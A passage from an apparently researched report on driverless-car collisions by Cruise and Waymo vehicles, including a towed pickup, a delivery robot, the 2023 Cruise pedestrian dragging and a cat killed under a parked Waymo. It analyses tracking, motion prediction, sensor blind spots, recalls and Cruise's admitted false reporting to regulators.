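Cruise updated its fleet on 25 March, two days after the collision. It decided on 29 March to file a recall, and the form is dated 3 April. Manufacturers usually issue recalls so that owners will have their vehicles repaired. Cruise and General Motors owned all the cars, however, and Cruise had already updated the 300 affected automated driving systems, so the recall mainly put the fault on public record.

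Cruise called the fault exceptionally rare. It said that its cars encountered buses like this one every day, that it had driven over a million miles without a human driver, and that it knew of no other collision from the same cause. But Cruise told NHTSA that the faulty code arrived with a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, so any miles driven before then are not evidence of how often the code would cause a crash. Cruise also said that similar collisions were extremely unlikely in its simulations, even under very similar conditions, but it did not publish the numbers.

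The company also did not describe what the update changed. It said this specific issue would not recur, a narrower claim than saying the software now handles partly hidden vehicles well. Two days is enough to correct a known error and replay the incident, but seems short for checking how the correction affects the car's behaviour around every other long vehicle.

### The pickup towed through Phoenix

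On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck did not stop, and minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) states that neither car was carrying passengers and that no one was injured.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), a copy of the federal report on the first collision, gives the time as 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, which would be 11:25 in Phoenix. The Waymo car was heading south in the left lane at a listed speed of 35 mph. The tow truck was driving straight along the centre left-turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the Waymo car's lane. For the second collision, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023) lists the time as 10:27 and the Waymo car's speed as 23 mph. By then the tow truck was heading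 east, still in the centre turn lane with the pickup sticking out. The front left of the Waymo car made contact in both collisions.

The impacts were much gentler than the listed speeds suggest, because the pickup was moving in the same direction as the cars. Waymo described the damage as minor, though it reported that one vehicle needed towing as a result of the second collision.

The pickup was unusual because its rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), meaning that the wheels there pointed to one side. Since the pickup faced backwards, these must have been its front wheels.

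An ordinary trailer has wheels that do not steer, and it quickly lines up behind the vehicle towing it. Let ψ be the angle between the trailer and the direction of towing, v the speed, and L the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels. On a straight road, the angle changes at the rate

dψ/dt = −(v/L) sin ψ

The minus sign means the angle shrinks. At 30 mph, a trailer with L = 3.5 metres that starts 20 degrees out of line is only about 3 degrees out of line after half a second. But if the trailer's wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the trailer settles at the angle that lets them roll straight down the road. It stays 20 degrees out of line while the truck drives straight, with its wheels about 1.2 metres to one side of the truck's path. The pickup in Phoenix behaved like this, although Waymo has not published the angle.

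Two common assumptions are wrong for a vehicle in this position. If the software assumes that vehicles move along the line of their own bodies, it will predict that the pickup is travelling diagonally. At 30 mph and 20 degrees, the pickup would move 4.6 metres sideways per second, more than the width of a lane. If the software assumes that towed vehicles line up behind the tow truck, it will predict that the pickup is about to swing into the centre turn lane. Under either assumption, the software could predict that the pickup would soon be out of the Waymo car's path.

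Waymo attributes the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, but does not disclose which path its software predicted. A car changing lanes also sits at an angle to its lane, but only for a second or two. The pickup never straightened out, so software that expected it to leave the lane would have been wrong again at every update, even though the pickup's tracked positions would have formed a straight path down the road. As with the bicycle prediction in Tempe, an assumption about how such objects move seems to have outweighed the movement that the sensors measured.

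The company has not published the category its software assigned to the pickup either. "Vehicle", "pickup" and "vehicle under tow" would all have been correct, but none of them indicates that the wheels at the back were turned. A human driver approaching from behind would probably not have noticed the wheels, but could have seen that the pickup was staying in the lane and kept away from it.

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars were exceptionally unlikely to meet vehicles in this configuration. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the software handled the situation. Two Waymo cars are known to have approached this pickup, and both hit it. Unless others passed it safely, the software may have failed almost every time it met a vehicle towed like this. Two human drivers might well have reacted differently from each other, but cars with identical software are likely to repeat the same mistake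 until the company updates them.

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December and began to install new software on 20 December. It finished on 12 January 2024, so some cars may have kept the old version for a month after the collisions. After further talks with the agency, Waymo's internal safety board decided on 7 February to file a recall covering 444 automated driving systems (the year is misprinted as 2023 on the form). The form is dated 16 February, but a letter from NHTSA dates the report to 13 February. By then every car had the new software, and the recall required no further change. Waymo said that it had rigorously tested the update, but it did not publish the results or a description of the new motion model.

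### The delivery robot in Los Angeles

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot, a small wheeled vehicle that carries orders along pavements. According to the federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the Waymo car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a red hand signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the street the car was turning into, and the car began its turn into the rightmost lane. The robot then moved forward again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 mph.

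TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot reaches the kerb, backs up a little and heads for the ramp just before the car hits it. Waymo told TechCrunch that the robot had paused at the kerb, which does not quite match the company's federal report. The federal report lists damage to both the car and the robot, whereas TechCrunch reports none. The car had no passengers.

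Waymo said the car braked hard before the impact. At 4 mph (1.8 metres per second), a car that slows at 7 metres per second squared needs another 23 centimetres to stop. If the car was turning at 10 mph, for example, braking about a twentieth of a second sooner would have avoided the collision. A slightly slower turn or a little more room would also have been enough.

When TechCrunch asked whether the car had detected the robot, a Waymo spokesperson said the software had correctly identified it as an inanimate object. The spokesperson added that the software adapts its behaviour to the type of road user, with more caution around children and pedestrians, for example.

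The label "inanimate object" is accurate and useful for deciding how much risk to accept. Hitting a delivery robot is far less serious than hitting a child, and a car should not swerve towards a person to avoid a robot. But the label is a poor basis for predicting movement, because it groups delivery robots, which can start, stop and reverse without warning, with dumpsters and cardboard boxes. Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling this robot, as was still its practice at intersections, so the robot's next movement depended on a person the car could not observe.

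Applying the motion model for pedestrians would only partly solve the problem, because pedestrians rarely reverse a short distance to line up with a ramp, and they often look at an approaching car before stepping out. A category for small self-propelled machines would be more useful. It could combine a low estimate of harm from a collision with a wide range of possible movements, including a restart at any moment. The spokesperson's phrase may not be the category Waymo's software uses, and the software might already have such a class. If so, its prediction or its choice of when to turn was still not cautious enough here.

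Federal crash reporting had no category for the robot either. The report lists the other party as "Other, see Narrative", so anyone counting collisions with delivery robots has to read the narratives.

Cars also cannot rely on delivery robots to obey traffic signals. On 26 October 2026 a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The driver of a city bus braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports nine injured, and the city's transport company said up to nine. Starship blamed the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals for pedestrians and vehicles.

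The bus in Tallinn had a human driver, and its sharp stop injured people even though the object ahead was only a robot. The injuries support Waymo's view that software should distinguish a robot from a pedestrian when it decides how hard to brake. They also make early prediction more valuable, because a vehicle that anticipates the robot's next move can brake gently.

### Buses and trailers in 2025 and 2026

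Several federal crash reports from 2025 and 2026 describe collisions between Waymo cars and buses, trucks or trailers, but none is a clear repeat of the collisions in San Francisco and Phoenix. Most list the Waymo car's speed as zero. Platform Aeronaut records that in August 2025 a car waiting to turn left in Phoenix was in a collision with a pickup towing a flatbed trailer. It has a similar report from San Francisco in February 2026, where a car had moved towards the kerb and stopped, still partly in its lane, to yield to a heavy truck.

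Two more reports from San Francisco list the Waymo car at 0 mph. In March 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, a car stopped before a crosswalk to yield to pedestrians while an oncoming bus was starting a left turn. Platform Aeronaut also records a collision in May with a camping trailer, after the pickup towing it stopped ahead of the Waymo car.

Platform Aeronaut lists two other collisions in which the Waymo car was moving. The first happened at 12 mph in Phoenix in December 2025, when the car was turning right and a box truck was in the lane to its left. The second was with a bus in Mountain View in February 2026, at 4 mph during a right turn.

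These reports give positions and speeds but not the software's predicted paths, so they do not show whether a wrong motion model contributed. A stationary car can still be at fault if it stopped where a long vehicle needed room. When a truck turns, its trailer cuts the corner. If the hitch follows a circle of radius R and the trailer's wheels are a distance L behind it, the wheels settle on a circle of radius √(R² − L²). With a radius of 12 metres and a trailer length of 9 metres, the wheels run about 4 metres inside the hitch's path. A short turn ends before the difference becomes that large, but a car that predicts only the path of the truck's cab could still stop in the trailer's way.

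A correct label can also lead to a wrong decision when the software predicts no movement at all. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that yielded to a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including both public buses and school buses. While yielding, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move. That may be right for a city bus waiting to pull out, but the car should stay where it is when a school bus has its stop arm out, because the bus is holding traffic so that children can cross.

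## The pedestrian thrown under a Cruise car in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, after redacting much of the technical detail. Cruise also supplied the data, and Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, built a second-by-second timeline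 from the same documents. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recommends assuming that the documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. If they do, their findings against Cruise are more credible than those in its favour.

### From the green light to the impact

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light at Market Street in the right-hand of two lanes, with the Nissan to its left. Its lidar first detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the car hit her, and the software correctly classified her as a pedestrian. After the light turned green, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and walked from right to left across the path of both cars. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

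| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
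| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, and the car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing the lane. But oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

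According to Exponent, by 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. That was almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The software checked whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, but it did not consider that the pedestrian and the Nissan might collide.

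Slowing down a little would have given the Cruise car more time, even though no software could have calculated where the woman would land. A car that brakes hard whenever the paths of two other road users cross would produce many false alarms on a busy street, but easing off gently is much less risky. Once the Nissan had hit her, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, the hazard was real. Koopman's timeline shows the Cruise car holding its speed for about a second after that collision and then gently accelerating.

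### How the software lost her

The Nissan carried the woman for 1.7 seconds, first on its hood and then on its roof. During this time the Cruise car's software lost its continuous track of her, 2.0 seconds before the impact according to Koopman. It still classified her correctly on occasion, the last time 0.3 seconds before the impact. A plausible explanation is that a person tumbling over a car does not have the posture or movement of a pedestrian, and that the lidar points from her body may have been hard to separate from the Nissan's. The published parts of the analysis do not confirm this.

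The car finally braked because it detected occupied space ahead, although the software could not reliably identify what was there. Cruise had designed the software to treat an unidentified object like this as a possible person. This rule was safer than Uber's in 2018, which treated unknown objects as stationary, and it let the car brake without identifying the object. But the software had no accurate track of the object, so it could not predict that it was about to enter the lane. The software predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before impact and sent the commands at 0.25 seconds. The car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit the pedestrian.

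Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if the software had requested braking by the time she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car was then 6.55 metres from the point of impact. Exponent's stopping time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds from about this speed implies a deceleration of roughly 7 metres per second squared and a braking distance of 4.7 metres. The remaining 1.8 metres allows for a delay of about 0.2 seconds before the brakes take hold.

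Software needs time to process sensor data, so a car that responded only after she landed would almost certainly have hit her, but it could have done so at a lower speed. By the same figures, if the car had requested braking 0.3 seconds earlier, the impact speed would have dropped to about 12 mph.

### Whether a human driver could have avoided the first impact

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the woman in similar circumstances. The conclusion does not rule out that some drivers could have avoided her, and how well the evidence supports it depends on when the hypothetical driver is assumed to start responding.

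Exponent is clearly right that an attentive driver could not have avoided hitting her if the response time is counted from the moment she landed. It gives a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers facing an expected hazard. At 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.1 seconds to respond travels 9 metres before braking, and the car was only 6.55 metres from the point of impact when she landed.

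A driver who responded to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.9 seconds. Exponent allows 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. These add up to at least 3.1 seconds, which is more than the driver had, but the sum overstates how early the driver must react because it treats the car as if it stayed at full speed while braking.

When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would strike her, based on the recorded speeds. From 17.6 mph (7.9 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 4.4 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 2.4 seconds, for the driver to respond. Some drivers within Exponent's own range would have stopped in time if they had noticed the collision and recognised the danger to their own lane. Exponent points out that glare or the windscreen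 pillar could have hidden the collision, and that few drivers expect a person to be thrown across from the next lane.

The comparison also assumes that the human driver would have been going as fast as the Cruise car. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or act as necessary to protect the pedestrian, and Koopman argues that the Cruise car may have broken this rule by accelerating. If a driver had held 13.5 mph (6 metres per second) from the moment the pedestrian left the lane, the car would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 6.55. A driver who then took 1.6 seconds to respond would have needed only about 12.3 metres to stop.

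Many human drivers would have accelerated too, since the light was green and the pedestrian had left their lane. The Nissan's driver accelerated towards her while she was still in front of it. So an ordinary driver might well have hit her, but a cautious one would have had a good chance of stopping.

By Exponent's calculation, the Nissan's collision came 2.1 seconds before the last moment at which a brake request would have been early enough to avoid the pedestrian. This contradicts the statement in Exponent's summary that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if the software had reacted to that collision. Exponent does list as a contributing factor the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane.

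### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

Cruise's collision detection subsystem determined what the car did after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), this depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stop and stay in place, but in many it would pull over out of traffic.

Losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference at this stage, because the subsystem treated anything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user (a person outside a vehicle). The error was in the location of the impact.

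To locate an impact, the subsystem used the tracked positions of objects just before contact. But the woman was low on the ground and close to the front of the car, where the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars the subsystem relied on. Only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, was in their view. Because of these incomplete detections, the software placed her beside the car. It recorded a side impact, but the front bumper had hit her, and the left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds later.

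The subsystem rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. This may be reasonable on average, since a person struck by the side of a car is less likely to end up beneath it. In this collision, the rating led the software to select what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

Even this choice should not have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to find an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was, even though the software had misclassified the impact. Instead, it set off again after stopping for about a twentieth of a second.

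### The evidence that a person was under the car

The car dragged the woman for about seven seconds, and several of its sensors recorded signs of her. The clearest came from the left wide-angle camera, which showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that developers had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under the car. A person watching the video could tell from the legs that someone was trapped, but a classifier trained on whole or partly hidden pedestrians may have no category for them.

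The wheel data also contained repeated signs of the pedestrian. The anti-lock brakes activated when the left front wheel ran over her. About two seconds after the car set off again, the traction control system registered a slipping wheel because her body was resisting the car's motion. The left rear wheel then turned by a different amount from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software classified the accumulated difference as a malfunction of the car. It never linked the wheel data to a person, but its response to the malfunction stopped the car and ended the dragging. The car might otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to pull over.

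The third piece of evidence was the software's record of what had just happened. It had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute and lost her after another car hit her a few metres away. The Cruise car then hit an object that the software treated as a possible person. No single piece of evidence proved that she was under the car, but together they made it likely enough that the car should not have moved until someone had checked.

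The software did not combine them because the subsystem that chose the response relied on the object's tracked position, which was wrong. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. Apart from the map error, the components seem to have worked as Cruise intended, but the design did not adequately provide for a person under the car. Driverless cars generally have a blind area underneath, which also hid a cat under a stopped Waymo in 2025.

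### The decision to move

Reaction time cannot excuse the dragging. A driver had only seconds to notice the danger and stop before the first impact, but afterwards the car was stationary and only had to stay that way. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent used an attentive driver as the benchmark when it excused the first impact, and by the same benchmark the Cruise car failed after that impact. Not every human driver meets this standard, since the Nissan's driver hit her and left.

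Cruise designed the pull-over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, such a stop is not necessarily the least risky option. A car left in a live lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. In the months before the crash, San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about driverless cars blocking streets. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have influenced the design, though the published analysis contains no such statement.

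These drawbacks usually grow over minutes, whereas moving a car with a person underneath causes severe injury at once, so a short wait would have done little harm. The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, where staff could see and hear what had happened within about five seconds of the impact. By the time a three-second video of the collision reached them, the car had already begun to pull over, according to Fortune (2024). One of the staff later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. A person could understand what the software had failed to interpret, but the car pulled over without waiting for staff to review it.

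If the car had been required to wait for human approval before moving after any possible impact with a person, it would not have dragged the pedestrian, even though it misidentified the type of impact and had the wrong map. Such a rule would not help when the car fails to register a contact, as may happen with a small animal.

### The recall

Cruise filed the recall on 7 November 2023 for the collision detection subsystem in all 950 of its driverless systems. It described the defect as a risk that the car would pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The remedy was a software update. Cruise told NHTSA that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had had this update. Cruise did not explain how the new software detects when the car should stay still, and the recall does not mention the map error.

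The update changed only what a car does after a collision. It did not address the acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision or the loss of tracking, so a car with the update might still have hit her at the same speed. The update also got little testing in practice. Cruise installed it on test cars with human supervisors and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road.

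The day after the crash, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of people close to or underneath the cars. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for another three weeks.

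### Disclosure and the end of Cruise

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to show NHTSA a full video that day, but the connection failed and no one from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent the agency the video within hours, but NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the company left the dragging out of its federal crash reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it in an update on 3 November. Cruise also continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact, even though senior staff already knew it had moved again.

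Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise's first two federal crash reports contained nothing to suggest a second failure.

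California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 fine from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The injured woman reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million.

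Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had cars on public roads. General Motors had decided weeks earlier to shut the business (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA therefore never ruled on the Cruise car's behaviour before the first impact.

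## The cat under a stopped Waymo in San Francisco, 2025

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo car pulled away from the kerb on 16th Street in San Francisco and ran over a cat that had been sitting underneath it. The cat died soon afterwards. He was KitKat, a nine-year-old tabby who lived in a corner shop, Randa's Market, and was well known in the neighbourhood.

Like the woman under the Cruise car in 2023, the cat was in the one place the car's sensors could not reach. But the Waymo car had not hit anything beforehand. It was parked while its passengers boarded, so it could have avoided the collision by waiting.

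### Five accounts of the collision

Waymo first commented three days later, saying that its car had stopped to pick up passengers and "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, published the statement and interviewed two people who had just left a bar a few doors away. They remembered KitKat sitting in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked under it. As the car left, he headed for the pavement, and the right rear tyre ran over the back half of his body.

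In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released footage from his security camera. According to Mission Local, it shows KitKat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car moved. A woman crouched by the tyre and tried to get him away from the car. She then backed off a couple of feet, and the car left within seconds. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) identifies her as Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat 20 minutes earlier, and reports that he retreated towards the back of the car when she tried to lure him out.

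Waymo's federal crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), gives the same order of events as the video. While the passengers were boarding, the cat sat down partly under the front right corner of the car. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for him, and he moved further under the car. The car departed only after she had stepped back onto the pavement. Waymo filed the report in November, before the video became public, so the company had already given the regulator a different sequence from the one in its public statement.

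The main conflict is between Waymo's first statement and all the other accounts, including its own later one. This conflict matters because nobody can do much about a cat that runs under a moving car, but 25 seconds is plenty of time to act. The gap between the witnesses' seven seconds and the video's 25 is less serious. A cat sitting half under the front corner is both in front of the car and beneath it, and the witnesses may not have been watching the whole time. They are also not wholly independent of Brigman, since one of them, Benjamin Wallo, is her partner.

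A Waymo spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, later told The New York Times that the company had viewed the car's footage shortly after KitKat's death. Her description of it matched the shop's video. She said Waymo had left the woman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. This does not explain the claim that the cat ran under a car already in motion. Waymo may have used "darted" to describe KitKat's retreat when Brigman reached for him, moments before the car left. Waymo has not published its footage, which could settle the timing.

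There was very little time once the car started moving. The federal report lists its speed as 5 mph (2.2 metres per second), and the axles of this model, a Jaguar I-PACE, are about three metres apart. If KitKat was between the axles, the rear tyre had at most about three metres to travel before reaching the cat. A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 5 mph over that distance takes about 2.7 seconds.

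### What the car could detect

Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors in their undercarriage. She said the cars have no blind spots around them but, like cars with human drivers, have no view of the road directly below. Industry experts told Mission Local that sensors there would soon be too dirty to work.

Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* (2025), a newsletter article, attributes the collision to a general weakness in detecting objects close to the car. Lidar typically cannot resolve objects nearer than 30 to 50 centimetres, and according to the article, Waymo's cameras are mounted at windscreen height or above, too high to cover the ground beside the wheels. Waymo has worked on this problem. It has short-range lidars and holds a patent, listed in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC*, on close-in cameras that detect objects within a few metres of the car.

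The car's cameras evidently recorded KitKat before he disappeared under it, because the federal report describes which side he came from and where he sat. The software may not have detected him at the time, since Waymo's staff wrote the narrative afterwards and a person reviewing footage can find a cat that the software missed. If the software did detect him, it could account for him under the car only by keeping a record of where he had gone.

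### Object permanence

Missy Cummings, who heads the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argues that driverless cars lack object permanence, the understanding, present even in very young children, that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Cummings told Mission Local that the car almost certainly detected KitKat in front of it but immediately lost track of him when he went underneath, because automated vehicles "don't have a memory". A person who saw a cat go under a car would know it was still there and could check before driving off. She called such an event "100 percent foreseeable" and said Waymo had not paid enough attention to the details of the Cruise crash.

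Taken literally, her claim about memory is wrong. Driverless cars store tracking histories, and some maintain an estimate for an object that has passed out of view. In 2021 Waymo gave the example of a car that overtakes a slow truck on a freeway and disappears behind it. Waymo's software retains the possibility that the car is still there and allows for it before merging. The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in 2023 also kept an estimate for the bus's hidden front section, and crashed because its software relied on that estimate too heavily.

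How long the software keeps such a record matters more here. A typical tracker predicts where each object will be in the next scan and looks for a detection near that spot. If it finds none, it still moves the estimate forward, but it deletes the object's record after a set number of misses. DeepSORT, a video tracker widely used by researchers since 2017, allows 30 missed frames by default, or one second at 30 frames per second. Waymo has not published its limits.

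On an open road, it makes sense for the software to drop an object after a second or two without detections. The object has usually left or was a false alarm, and a car that braked for every outdated record would make little progress. But the sensors cannot detect an animal under a parked car, however long it stays, so a lack of detections there is not evidence that the animal has left.

If the sensors cover every side of the car, as Waymo says, the software could record that a cat went under and keep the record until one came out. It would not need to estimate the cat's position either. Suppose that half of all cats leave within 25 seconds and that the sensors detect 90% of those that do. After 25 seconds, 50 of 100 cats would still be underneath and 5 would have left undetected. If the sensors have detected no cat leaving by then, the chance that it is still there is 50 in 55, or 91%.

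According to the federal report, KitKat was only partly under the car until Brigman reached for him, so he may have been completely hidden for just a few seconds. A tracker that keeps hidden objects on record for several seconds could still have been tracking him, so the failure might lie elsewhere. The software may have failed to detect the cat at all, or it may have checked for obstacles only on the road ahead, where the cat no longer was. Ahmed Banafa, a lecturer at San Jose State University, suspects that Waymo had not trained the car properly to react to an animal in front of it.

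Waymo has not published the software's record of the event, so it is unclear which of these explanations is correct. Cummings also wanted to know whether the car registered that it had struck something and whether it alerted a remote operator. Her narrower point is still sound, because the car drove off with a cat underneath it, whatever the software had stored.

Scott Moura, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that software also has to predict how an animal will behave and how it might react to the car's movement. This is hard in traffic, where the car has to act. The problem hardly arises at the kerb, because a car can stay put without knowing which way the cat will run.

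### The woman beside the tyre

The car also had evidence of a hazard that did not depend on detecting the cat. An adult had walked up, crouched at the front corner and looked underneath. According to Barna, the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path. The software therefore seems to have correctly treated Brigman as an obstacle, since the car waited for her to move and did not touch her. But it does not seem to have treated her crouching as a sign that something might be under the car.

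Matthew Wansley, who specialises in automotive technology at the Cardozo School of Law in New York, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting what a passer-by will physically do. They can also interpret a police officer's hand signals. He thought the car probably could not work out that someone crouching and looking under it might mean there was a problem. He said people constantly make such inferences, but that making them sounded like "a hard problem for an automated driving system".

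Brigman was not signalling to anyone, so to use her behaviour, the software would have had to infer from her posture that something no sensor could detect was under the car. That is a different task from predicting her path or reading a hand signal, which has a fixed meaning and is aimed at the driver. Training examples are rare, and recordings often don't show whether anything was under the car. People also crouch beside cars to tie a shoe or pick up their keys.

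Even so, a weak clue can justify a short wait. Suppose that in a million pickups, someone crouches beside the car 100 times, and an animal or a person is underneath in 5 of those cases. Software that ignored all 100 would be right 95% of the time, but waiting an extra ten seconds in each case would add less than 17 minutes of delay across the million pickups. The clue is much stronger when the software has a record of a cat at the spot where the person is reaching.

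Waymo's vision-language model is too slow to control a moving car, but a stopped car has time to run it, so computing speed need not have been an obstacle. Waymo has not disclosed whether the car on 16th Street used such a model that night.

### Whether a human driver would have waited

Cummings's comparison assumes that the driver saw the cat go under the car, which would have been difficult from the driver's seat. Suppose a driver's eyes are 1.4 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 0.9 metres high and 2.2 metres away. The driver could not see a cat 30 centimetres tall unless it was at least 2.6 metres ahead of the bumper. KitKat was at the front right corner, on the far side from an American driver, at night. A driver might have seen him leave the pavement, but the car's own cameras were better placed to record him.

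A driver would have had a much better chance of noticing Brigman. She told The New York Times she believed a human would have stopped and asked if everything was all right. With a driver in the car, she could also have tapped on the window. She did not know whether to hit one of the cameras or scream, and she froze. She later wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car, but Wallo told her that would have been far too risky.

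On the other hand, Brigman had stepped back onto the pavement, which a driver could easily have taken as a sign that it was safe to go. Taxi drivers at a late pickup also have to attend to passengers, a phone and traffic. According to the federal report, the passengers had just boarded and had not yet fastened their seatbelts. A driver who waited for that would have given Brigman more time, but many drivers don't wait.

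Waymo's defenders point out that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year. Changing Lanes adds that the city's animal-control service had handled the bodies of 12 other cats struck by cars in the weeks before KitKat's death. These figures are reasonable evidence that driverless cars are not the main danger to cats. But they do not give a rate per mile, which matters because there were only about 1,000 Waymo cars in the whole Bay Area. The comparison is also of little use in this case because a woman was kneeling at the Waymo's bumper, a warning that a driver who never notices a cat dart across the road at 30 mph does not get.

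A hurried driver could have done exactly what the Waymo did, but an attentive one, even without seeing the cat, would probably have noticed the woman and hesitated, which might well have been enough to avoid hitting it.

### Sensors, signals and checks

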